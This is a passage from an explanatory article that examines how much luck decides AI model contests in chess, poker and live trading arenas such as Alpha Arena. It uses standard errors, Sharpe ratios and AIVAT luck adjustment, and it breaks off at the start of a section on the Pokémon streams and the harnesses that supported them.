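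Informal contests are much worse at separating models of similar strength. tontuftechies rates Grok 4 only 54 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that Grok 4 would win about 58% of their games. One deciding game between them could not establish which was stronger, whichever one reached the final.

The newest full table, published in a paper by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues in September 2026, covers models available in February 2026, so today's leading models are not in it. Each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour. In a second version of the contest, each game started from one of 20 popular openings.

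| Model | Elo | 95% interval | Elo with set openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | 252 |
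| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | fixed | 0 |

These ratings use a scale that starts at DeepSeek V3.2, not the human rating scale, so o3's 1009 does not mean that it has got worse since Kaggle estimated its human rating at 1686. o3 and Grok 4 are the only models from the 2025 exhibition in the new table, and o3 is still well ahead.

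The broad groups look reliable. Both Gemini 3 models are rated about 300 points above o3, which corresponds to winning roughly 85% of games, and their intervals don't overlap with o3's. The ranking also stayed almost the same when the openings were changed.

The exception was at the top, where the two Gemini models swapped places. In the main table they are 28 points apart, which predicts a 54% win rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Confirming an advantage that small would take about 1,200 games between them, and they played 40. Kelly announced a livestreamed match between the two for 4 February 2026, but its result can't have shown much about which is stronger. o3 and GPT-5.2 are also hard to tell apart, as are the three Claude models.

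Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that giving every pair the same number of games is inefficient. Gemini 3 Pro should beat DeepSeek V3.2 about 1,999 times in 2,000, so after the first few wins, further games between them add almost no information. The gap in strength between them has to be estimated mostly through chains of results involving the models in the middle, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that strength is one-dimensional. The researchers propose playing more games between closely matched models, whose order is still in doubt.

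The researchers also recorded more than wins and losses. They used Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout the games. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middlegame. The researchers also counted retries after illegal or badly formatted moves. The best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 a game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. Differences that large show up within a handful of games. However, moves within one game are far from independent, so a 60-move game doesn't provide as much evidence as 60 separate games. A model that makes fewer illegal moves also won't necessarily win.

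## Can luck be taken out of a contest?

Chess results are noisy even though the game contains no chance. Poker results are noisier still because of the luck of the deal. However, everyone knows the probability of each card, so an organiser can estimate how much a player gained from good cards and subtract it.

### PokerBattle.ai

In 2025 the developer Max Pavlov ran a five-day contest of no-limit Texas hold'em between nine language models. In this form of poker, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones and may bet everything at any point. Before each deal, two players must place bets called the small blind ($10 here) and the big blind ($20). The models started with $100,000 each in play money and played 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*.

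OpenAI's o3 won the all-AI poker tournament, finishing $36,691 up, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $33,641 and Grok at $28,796. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributed the win to o3 "playing the most consistent game".

Poker players measure results in big blinds won per hundred hands, or bb/100. o3 won 1,835 big blinds in about 3,800 hands, or 48 bb/100. Claude won 44 bb/100 and Grok won 38. A strong professional wins around 5 bb/100 (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*), so the three models had very weak opponents, a lot of luck, or both.

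To judge the luck, one needs to know how much results vary from hand to hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had a poker program play a million two-player hands against itself with stacks of 100 big blinds, the same starting stacks as in Pavlov's contest. The standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand. It grows with the square root of the number of hands, so over a hundred hands it is ten times as large, or 130. The standard error of a win rate over 3,799 hands is then

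130/√37.99 ≈ 21 bb/100.

This is only approximate for PokerBattle.ai. Players fold more often at a nine-player table, which reduces the swings, but some stacks grew far beyond 100 big blinds, which increases them. With a standard deviation of 100, the standard error would be 16.

o3's 48 bb/100 is between 2.3 and 3 standard errors above zero. The best of nine equal models would do this well about one time in ten with the larger standard error and one in eighty with the smaller. So o3 probably did beat this table.

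The results don't show whether o3 is better than Claude. They finished 4 bb/100 apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 30. Two equal models would finish at least this far apart nine times in ten. Confirming a real difference of 4 bb/100 would take about 1.6 million hands per model, or six years at the contest's pace.

Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes a pot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro put in 500 big blinds, or $10,000, with a pair of queens against o3's pair of aces. o3 finished only $3,050 ahead of Claude, so a different result in that one hand could have changed the final order.

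The clearest result was the last-place finish of Meta's Llama 4, which lost its entire $100,000, more than six standard errors below breaking even. It played over 60% of its hands, far too many, and the other models adjusted their play to get into pots with it. The top three won $99,128 between them, almost exactly what Llama lost, so the contest may largely have measured which models won Llama's money.

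Organisers of computer poker competitions have dealt with this problem by naming two winners. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* describes one ranking by total chips and another that repeatedly eliminates the biggest loser. Ranking by total chips rewards a player for beating weak opponents, while elimination favours one that does well against strong opponents.

Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, thought 3,800 were too few to rank the models firmly but enough to show patterns in how they played. That seems right, because a few huge pots can dominate a model's winnings, but it still makes many decisions over 3,800 hands.

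### Playing the same cards again

Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. In 2015, four poker professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico and won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin professionals consider huge. With a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands, that margin is only about two standard errors above zero. Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers had built Claudico, called the result a statistical tie.

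A remedy that takes fewer resources is to deal the same cards twice and swap the seats. Suppose model A gets aces against model B's queens and wins 60 big blinds. In the replay, B gets the aces and wins 45. A is 15 ahead over the two hands, and neither model had better cards overall. This is practical with language models because the organiser can leave the first hand out of the prompt for the second, while a human would remember it.

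Softmax runs a poker contest this way, with equal stacks at the start of every hand so that early luck doesn't carry over. Gamelab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* applies the same idea to gin rummy and reports that reaching statistical significance still takes hundreds or thousands of games. If A's results in the two versions of a hand have a correlation of −0.5, the pair has half the variance of two unrelated hands, so the contest needs half as many hands.

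The swap doesn't remove all luck. A model may happen to bluff just when its opponent has a strong hand, and once the players act differently in the replay, using the same cards does less to even out luck. Larger tables also need more replays. With ten models, it takes ten replays for every model to play every seat.

For its initial ranking, Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had ten models play ten fixed sets of shuffles at one table, each set in ten random seating orders, for a total of 100 games of 100 hands. The raw results were so noisy that the winner under one seating went out early under another. The same model's final chip count also swung widely when Vals AI kept the seating and changed only the shuffles.

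Dealing the same cards to different models lets observers compare their decisions directly. In one hand, models in the same seat with the same pair of aces had results ranging from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. Skill doesn't explain all of this difference, because the other players could also act differently each time.

GPT-5.2 came first in the final table of 17 models, though Vals AI said that no model dominated. GPT-5.1 had finished seven places below GPT-5, and Vals AI described GPT-5.2's result as a recovery. That result could also be partly luck, because the test can rate a new model on as few as 50 games, or 5,000 hands.

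### Subtracting the luck

Burch and colleagues' AIVAT is the most effective remedy for luck. It starts with the number of chips a player won or lost and adjusts it in three ways.

The simplest is a correction for the cards. Before a card comes, a program estimates what the hand would be worth to the player after each card that could come, and averages these estimates. Say the average is +2 big blinds, and the actual card raises the estimate to +12. The correction is

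average estimate − estimate after the actual card = 2 − 12 = −10,

so AIVAT takes ten big blinds off the player's result. If the card had instead lowered the estimate to −4, AIVAT would have added six. Over all the cards that could come, weighted by their probabilities, these corrections average exactly zero. That is true even when the estimates are bad, so a bad estimate removes less noise but doesn't favour either player.

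AIVAT then does the same for the choices of any player whose strategy is known. Good poker players choose partly at random. If a program bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, whether it bluffs in a given hand is luck for its opponent, and AIVAT can subtract that luck too.

AIVAT also replaces the single result with an average over every hand the program, whose strategy is known, could have held. This works because the language model can't see the program's cards, so it would have acted the same way if the program had held different ones. The average gives more weight to hands with which the program would have been more likely to bet as it did.

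In the Provost and colleagues paper, GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips over 5,000 hands against a very strong program. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for choices by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4 left −17.84, so GPT-5.4 played a losing game despite winning chips.

In the self-play test by Burch and colleagues, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, a factor of 3.2. The number of hands required depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a contest needs only about a tenth as many. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915, so 50,000 would have cost about $19,000. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) counts the tests of DeepStack and Pluribus, two well-known poker programs, among the landmark uses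 of AIVAT.

But AIVAT requires at least one player's strategy, including the probability of every action. A specialised poker program can supply these probabilities, but a language model normally can't. When two language models play each other, the organiser can still correct for the luck of the cards. In the same self-play test, that correction alone cut the standard deviation by 18%, which reduces the number of hands needed by only about a third.

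### The GTO Wizard benchmark

GTO Wizard, a company that makes poker study tools, tested language models against its own program, GTO Wizard AI, in March 2026. Each model played 5,000 two-player hands, with stacks reset to 200 big blinds before every hand. Provost and colleagues also tested simple baselines, including a player that always folds. Some of their results, in bb/100:

| Player | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Actual chips |
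|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 |
| Grok 4 (high reasoning) | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |

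If the models had been ranked by actual chips, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first and second, apparently beating a superhuman program, and GPT-5.3 would have come sixth. After the adjustment for luck, every model lost. The invitation to challengers on GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* includes the words "None have won".

Luck adjustment doesn't settle every comparison. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4.3 bb/100 apart with a standard error of 5.3, so either could be better. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The paper's main results make the leading GPT models look more precisely measured than they are, because the margins printed for them are one standard error, while those for Claude, Gemini and Grok are about two. The table above uses one standard error throughout.

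### Grok's two results

Grok 4 did about as well in this test as a player that folds every hand. The 4.6-point gap between them is well within the margin of error, and Provost and colleagues, who rank players by the lower end of their confidence intervals, placed the folding player higher. Yet Grok had come third at PokerBattle.ai, with a win rate far above a professional's.

Luck could explain part of this. At PokerBattle.ai, Grok's 38 bb/100 was only 1.8 standard errors above zero if the larger estimate of the error is right. But the two contests also required different play. A two-player game forces a model to play many mediocre hands, because it pays a blind every hand. Folding everything costs up to 75 bb/100 with two players and only about 17 with nine, so at a full table a model can wait for good cards. Van der Hoeven reports that Grok was among the models that played sensibly before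 the shared cards appeared, and that the models' weaknesses showed afterwards.

The opponents were also different. Grok could win money from Llama, while GTO Wizard AI makes very few mistakes to exploit. The Grok versions may also have differed. tbreak identifies the PokerBattle.ai entrant as Grok 4, but other reports give no version number. Even if the model was the same, the prompts and reasoning settings could have differed.

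Gemini 2.5 Pro also played in both contests. It finished below Grok at PokerBattle.ai but lost about 21 bb/100 less than Grok did against GTO Wizard AI, a gap of 2.3 standard errors. The order of the two models therefore reversed, assuming the same version of Grok played in both. This doesn't prove that Grok's third-place finish was undeserved, but the finish was poor evidence that Grok was good at poker in general.

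A big win rate against other language models is weak evidence of absolute strength, even when luck doesn't explain it. Ohanian's *LLM Poker Arena* ran 1,000-hand matches between every pair of six models and named GPT-5.2 the winner at +143 bb/100. That win rate, over 5,000 hands, is nearly eight standard errors above zero, so GPT-5.2 clearly beat this field. Two months later, the slightly newer GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both lost to GTO Wizard AI.

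### Kaggle's poker event

For both chess and poker, Kaggle combined a livestreamed knockout with a much larger test. Kelly announced that the top eight models on Kaggle's poker leaderboard would play two-player matches on 2–4 February 2026, and that Kaggle would publish the full leaderboard after the final. Big Al (2026), in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*, repeated the title of an interview by the poker professional Liv Boeree, in which the number of hands is given as 900,000.

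Here too, the full table deserves much more weight than the streamed winner. Suppose a model has an advantage of 10 bb/100 over each opponent, twice a strong professional's usual win rate. It would finish ahead in a 1,000-hand match about 60% of the time and win three such matches in a row only 21% of the time. If ten models shared 900,000 two-player hands equally, each would play 180,000, and the standard error would be about 3 bb/100 even without correcting for luck. That is enough to distinguish models whose win rates against the field differ by about 12 bb/100.

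### What a luck-adjusted score leaves out

A precise score against one opponent can miss serious weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who has noticed the pattern.

GTO Wizard AI approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game, and it doesn't adapt to its opponent. Provost and colleagues therefore say that their benchmark detects only actions that lose money against such a strategy, and misses actions that are fine in themselves but that a model takes too often or too rarely. For example, before the shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it re-raised. They think the models are probably highly exploitable, but they did not measure how much an adapting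 opponent would win.

weyxie, in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, goes further and argues that results against a program of this kind say little, because it isn't very hard to do okay against one. There is some support for this in GTO Wizard's own numbers. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 was no worse than that of Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, which had lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 in 2022. It would be rash to conclude that GPT-5.3 plays as well as Slumbot, particularly as the company may have improved its program since then. But weyxie's objection is too strong as a verdict on the whole benchmark. Poker is complicated enough that weak players make plenty of mistakes that cost money even against an opponent that never adapts, which is why the scores range from −16 to below −100.

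Measuring a model's exploitability directly means finding the best possible reply to its strategy. Softmax does this exactly for small versions of poker, but full Texas hold'em has far too many situations for that. A practical substitute would be to have a strong program study a model's past hands and then play against it. The benchmark also doesn't measure the opposite skill, because a model that excels at exploiting weak players gets no credit for it against GTO Wizard AI.

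The score also doesn't show why a model loses. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as suited. Many apparent bluffs at PokerBattle.ai also came from models misreading their cards, according to van der Hoeven, so counting bluffs would have been a bad way to measure how readily the models deceive.

AIVAT depends on knowing the odds of every card. No one knows the odds of tomorrow's bitcoin price, so the organiser of a trading contest cannot subtract luck in the same way.

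## Have the trading contests found a model that can trade?

No trading contest has shown that a language model can make money reliably. Some models made very large gains in some weeks, but the contests were too short to distinguish skill from luck, and most accounts finished with a loss. The best-documented contest is Nof1's Alpha Arena.

### Alpha Arena's first season

In Season 1, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded leveraged cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000. Two made a profit, but together the six lost 28% of their money.

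| Model | Final balance | Return | Balance according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | +22% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −31% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −57% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −63% | $4,126 |

Reports disagree about the final balances of the four losing models. The balances above follow from the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. The percentages in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) give the same balances almost to the dollar. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* gives the same results for Qwen and GPT-5, citing the organisers. ForkLog's balances for the losing models differ from these and are probably wrong, since its own article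 mentions that the contest's website showed different figures.

The leader changed several times. On 20 October, less than two and a half days after trading began, Claude's account was up 22.96%, according to a prompt that Nof1 published. That was slightly more than Qwen's eventual winning return, but Claude went on to lose almost a third of its starting money. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their starting money. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* has a table for 31 October with DeepSeek first at $14,764 and Qwen second at $13,121. Qwen won three days later, after DeepSeek had lost nearly all of its remaining profit.

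Qwen finished $1,743 ahead of DeepSeek, whose balance had fallen by more than $4,000 in the last three days. If the season had ended on the Friday instead of the Monday, a different model would have won. Before the season ended, Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that the standings could still change. It also said that its trial runs had produced different rankings from one run to the next.

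### Could a random trader have done as well?

When Qwen's and DeepSeek's gains were near their peak, the blogger Magnus Ross simulated traders that bought and sold the same six cryptocurrencies at random, with similar leverage and about as many trades (*Zero alpha*, 2025). About 10% of these random traders did as well as the best model had by then.

The number of entrants also matters, because any of the six models would have made news if it had doubled its money. If six traders act at random and independently, the chance that at least one gets a result in the top 10% of what random trading produces is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

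Ross then compared the final results with the same simulation and concluded that none of the models had done better than random. The simulation is approximate, since its results depend on the leverage and trading frequency that Ross chose. It also can't show that the models had no skill, because a skilled trader's results would often look random over such a short period.

Even identical traders can get different results. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on thousands of trading agents that their company, DX Research Group, ran for its users. Two agents with the same set-up started their turns at slightly different times, within 15 minutes of schedule, and one lost $88 while the other made $21. In a contest, that gap would have looked like a difference between models.

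### How long does a trading record have to be?

The usual measure of trading skill is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above a safe investment divided by the volatility of the returns. If a strategy earns an average of 20 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and its yearly returns typically vary by 20 points around their average, its Sharpe ratio is 1. Borrowing to double every position roughly doubles both numbers, so the ratio stays about the same. The Sharpe ratio is therefore a fairer measure than profit when some models take much larger positions than others.

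The Sharpe ratio also determines how long it takes to recognise skill. Let μ be the average yearly return above the safe investment and σ the yearly volatility, so that the Sharpe ratio *S* is μ/σ. Over *T* years, skill adds about μ*T*. If returns in different periods are independent, their variances add up as they do for chess games, so luck typically contributes σ√*T*. The ratio of skill to luck is then

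μ*T* / (σ√*T*) = *S*√*T*.

After *T* years, the average excess return of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of *S* is expected to be about *S*√*T* standard errors above zero. Reaching the usual threshold of about two takes *T* = 4/*S*² years, or four years for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. That is already a good strategy, since the ratio for the American stock market has been roughly 0.4 over the long run.

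| Length of record | Sharpe ratio needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 10.2 |
| 17 days | 9.3 |
| Six weeks | 5.9 |
| Six months | 2.8 |
| One year | 2.0 |
| Four years | 1.0 |

In Alpha Arena's seventeen days, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would on average finish only about 0.2 standard errors above zero. Comparing two traders is harder. It would take eight years to tell that trader apart from one with no skill, assuming their returns were uncorrelated and equally volatile. By then the developers would have replaced both models many times.

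A recent set of simulations agrees closely with this formula. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang 2026) had language models trade past periods of the US stock market, most about a year long. The formula gives a 95% confidence interval about 3.9 wide for a one-year Sharpe ratio, and the median width in 26 of these simulations was 3.9.

Thousands of decisions don't make up for the short season. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so five purchases in the same hour may amount to one bet on the whole market. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their error margins about 2.5 times too narrow, and they now treat the trading day as the unit of evidence, of which Alpha Arena had 17.

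Readers can't compare the Sharpe ratios shown during the contest with those that investment funds publish. Datawallet lists 0.42 for DeepSeek when it was up 48%, and Claude's prompt on 20 October gave 0.026 when Claude was up 23%. These can't be yearly ratios, so Nof1 must have calculated them over much shorter intervals.

### Season 1.5 and the missing Season 2

Nof1 held another round, Season 1.5, for two weeks from 20 November 2025. It had eight entrants, including models from the six original families and Kimi K2. The eighth was a "secret" model from a leading laboratory, according to ForkLog, and was apparently Grok 4.20. The models traded tokens that tracked six US technology stocks and the Nasdaq 100 index. Each model had a separate $10,000 account in each of four modes, so the total stake was $320,000:

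- **New Baseline:** the models received market news and had a memory.
- **Monk Mode:** they had to concentrate on protecting their capital.
- **Situational Awareness:** they could see their rivals' results and their own rank.
- **Max Leverage:** they had to use high leverage in every trade.

Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the total stake shrank by about a third, according to a Bloomberg report on ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.59% in Situational Awareness. Some of that gain is to be expected when picking the best of 32 accounts, but Grok 4.20 also made 12.11% over all four modes, Sina reports. This implies an average gain of almost 5% in the other three modes, while the other seven models lost about 40% on average.

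Grok 4.20's record is better evidence than Qwen's win in Season 1 because it covers four accounts instead of one, but it is still far from proof of skill. All four accounts traded the same seven assets in the same two weeks, so one good guess about technology stocks could have helped all of them. Grok 4.20 may also have done well mainly by trading less. It made 158 trades in Situational Awareness, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. Sina points out that we can't tell whether Grok 4.20 traded less because it saw its rivals' results or for some other reason.

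Qwen had won Season 1 with just 43 trades. Its trading pace then changed, which shows that one season's win is weak evidence of how the same family of models will trade in a different market with a different prompt.

Alpha Arena's Season 2 had not started by 27 November 2026, according to Sina, although Nof1 had described it as close to final in October 2025. In May 2026 the plan was to let the models search the web, think for longer, use more data and take several steps before trading. Sina reports that Season 2 will mostly test Nof1's own models, and that the company wants a longer contest with more comparison groups. All of Alpha Arena's public results so far date from 2025 and cover none of today's leading models.

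### Hong Kong's currency contest and the other arenas

The University of Hong Kong's business school began a longer contest in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded at live prices, mainly in currencies but also in precious metals and the S&P index. After six weeks, Qwen3.5 Plus was up 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 was down 15.1%, according to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well, GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the larger losses.

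The release contradicts itself about the winner. It ranks Qwen first in its key findings and results, but a later paragraph on risk credits Kimi with the strongest return. Qwen is the more likely winner, since the release repeats that claim and gives a figure for it. The paragraph about Kimi may refer to return relative to risk.

Qwen models finished first in both Season 1 and the Hong Kong contest. This could be luck, since Qwen would have had a one in ten chance of winning in Hong Kong even if all ten models had been equally good. The two winning Qwen models were also different versions, and a Grok model won the Alpha Arena round in between. DeepSeek fell from second place in Season 1 to last in Hong Kong.

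The business school also noticed that the trading results didn't match its earlier tests of reasoning, and took this as a sign that static benchmarks are no longer sufficient. That may be correct, but this contest is weak evidence for it. If luck largely decided the order, the results wouldn't match the reasoning scores however accurate those scores were. The school does say in its release that six weeks are only a snapshot, not a definitive measure of long-term ability.

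ThinkAdvisor reports that Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, counted results across 11 such arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Having one profitable model in an arena is very weak evidence of skill, because if each of eight unskilled models had a 30% chance of ending in profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time.

Risky betting can make most accounts lose money even without bad decisions. Suppose an account gains or loses 50% each week with equal probability. After two weeks, $100 has become $225, $75, $75 or $25, all equally likely. The average is still $100, but three of the four outcomes are losses. High leverage creates this pattern of a few big winners and many losers.

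Total losses are therefore more informative than the median. Luck and leverage alone shouldn't shrink the combined stake on average, so the losses of 28% in Season 1 and about a third in Season 1.5 need another explanation. Many models may have made the same wrong bet, because accounts that trade the same assets at the same time can all be unlucky together. Trading costs are another possible explanation.

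Profit is also a poor test of whether a model can trade. ThinkAdvisor takes Moran's count as a sign that most models struggled to beat the market, but a model can lose money in a crash and still do much better than the market, or make money in a boom and do worse.

### Why trade live at all?

Testing the models on past prices would allow much longer records. The main objection is *look-ahead bias*, which occurs when a test gives a trader information that it couldn't have had at the time. For example, a language model that has to trade as though it were March 2020 may have been trained on text describing the crash and rebound that followed.

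Wang measured this directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the stocks had a correlation of 0.69 with their actual order. For periods after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

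This kind of memory can look like trading skill. A follow-up paper, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), tested agents on trades around company earnings announcements. An agent based on Gemini earned 0.33% per announcement when it could see the company's name and the announcement came before the model's training data ended. It lost 0.26% on later announcements. No agent did better than buying before every announcement.

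Look-ahead bias can also come from careless handling of news. Wang gives the example of a headline published at 16:05, five minutes after the stock market closes. A test that matches news to prices by date alone lets the trader react to the headline at the 16:00 price. Wang tried a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. With news matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at the right minute and allowed trading only from the next morning, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

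Live trading avoids both problems, since nobody knows tomorrow's prices, and it includes real costs. In a simulation, the organiser has to guess how far the price would move while an order goes through, and when the exchange would close a losing leveraged position. Most accounts in Barton and colleagues' second fleet of agents used play money, and the software filled every order at exactly the current price. It also closed losing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

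The disadvantage of a live season is that organisers can't rerun it to find out how much of the result was luck, and next year's models won't face the same prices. A careful test on past data can repeat the same period, and in Wang's simulations two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

Wang took several precautions against look-ahead bias. The software released news minute by minute, and in some runs it hid company names and dates. Wang also replaced all prices and headlines after a given point with random ones and confirmed that nothing the model had seen up to that point changed. Six models made 91 runs through a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022 and the crash and rebound of 2020.

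None of the 91 runs showed statistically significant skill at picking stocks. To measure skill, Wang took each account's return and subtracted the part explained by its exposure to the overall market and to a few well-known investment styles, such as buying recent winners. What remained averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The average is more informative than any single run, because an advantage of less than about 14% a year in one run would not have been statistically significant.

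The falling market of 2022 shows why this subtraction matters. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 18.6%, and each of the six models lost less on average. They did so by keeping more than half their money out of stocks, but in a contest they would have looked like skilled defensive traders. The same caution hurt them in 2020. They sold most of their stocks during the crash and had only 42% of their money in stocks at the end of June, after much of the recovery. A simple rule that follows price trends made 67.4% that year, more than any of the models.

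The models in this study were small or mid-size, so stronger ones might do better. Barton and colleagues included leading models in a test on 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of three models' decisions. That test did not measure whether any of them would make money in a live market.

### What the losses do show

Contests are much better at revealing excessive trading than skill, because fees add up faster than luck. Suppose that opening and closing a position costs 0.1% of its size, and that luck typically moves the result of a trade by 1%. After *n* independent trades of equal size, fees total 0.1*n*% of one position, and luck typically amounts to √*n*%. After 43 trades, fees come to 4.3% and luck to 6.6%, so luck could easily hide the fees. After 1,418 trades, fees come to 142% of a position and luck to 38%. Two weeks are therefore enough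 to show that a model trading a hundred times a day has no advantage big enough to cover its fees.

In Nof1's early trials before Season 1, the models kept taking profits smaller than the fees, and trading costs largely determined the results. The company then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. The Hong Kong results fit the same pattern. DeepSeek and Claude each made more than 1,000 trades and lost heavily, while the three best models made between 500 and 800.

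But fees explain only part of the losses. Gemini made 238 trades in Season 1 and paid $1,331 in fees, less than a quarter of the $5,671 it lost. Qwen paid more, $1,654, because its positions were so large, and still won. Barton and colleagues compared losses with and without fees for a fleet of agents that traded cryptocurrency contracts in the summer of 2026. The agents lost $217,000 in about seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. In a sample of trades from August, the agents made a profit on 41%, while human amateurs on the same exchange made a profit on 50%.

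The fleet's records also show specific weaknesses. About 43% of its 6,400 positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss. The agents typically used fivefold leverage in both the calmest markets and the most volatile ones, where it is far more dangerous. Thousands of positions are decent evidence for these habits, but the results may not apply to other models or set-ups, because nearly all the agents ran on Qwen 3.7 Plus and their users had chosen many of the settings.

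A model that loses in these contests might still be useful to a professional trader. Jay Azhang, who founded Nof1, says that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data even to have a chance. Nof1 plans to sell such a system. Azhang also admits he made Season 1 hard on purpose by giving the models only numbers, which they don't handle very well. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it in public.

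Language models look better on narrower tasks. ThinkAdvisor describes a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, in which ten models could read company filings and analysts' forecasts. For the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT predicted the direction of earnings estimates correctly 68% of the time, the best result so far. Such predictions could help a human analyst, but a correct one earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

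Successful traders also have little reason to enter a public contest. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue who writes as magis, called the results of public trading bots "indistinguishable from random" in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*. Izydorczyk expects anyone who finds a working method to keep quiet, because trading on it pays better than gaining followers. So the lack of a proven winner in public is only weak evidence that no firm has one in private.

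## How much of a result belongs to the prompt and the harness?

Nof1 gave the Alpha Arena models only numbers, so their losses partly reflect that choice. Every contest scores a combination of model, prompt and harness. Changing the prompt or the harness can move a score as much as switching to another model. The best-known example is a set of livestreams in which models played Pokémon.

### The Pokémon streams

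In 2025, separate streams showed Claude, Gemini and GPT models playing Pokémon, a series of Nintendo role-playing games. The player explores a map, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges by beating gym leaders, and then faces four stronger trainers. In late April, according to TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had all eight badges and was nearing the final battles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had never got past its third badge and was back in an early cave after a restart. Claude had also taken about 215,000 actions to Gemini's 68,000, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Gemini later finished the game.

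As the post points out, the two models were not playing under the same conditions. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran Claude's stream, and Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran Gemini's. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, compared what the early harnesses supplied besides the picture on the screen:

| Stream | Information in text | Tools | Notes |
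|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location, walkable tiles, state of its team | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries saved in files |
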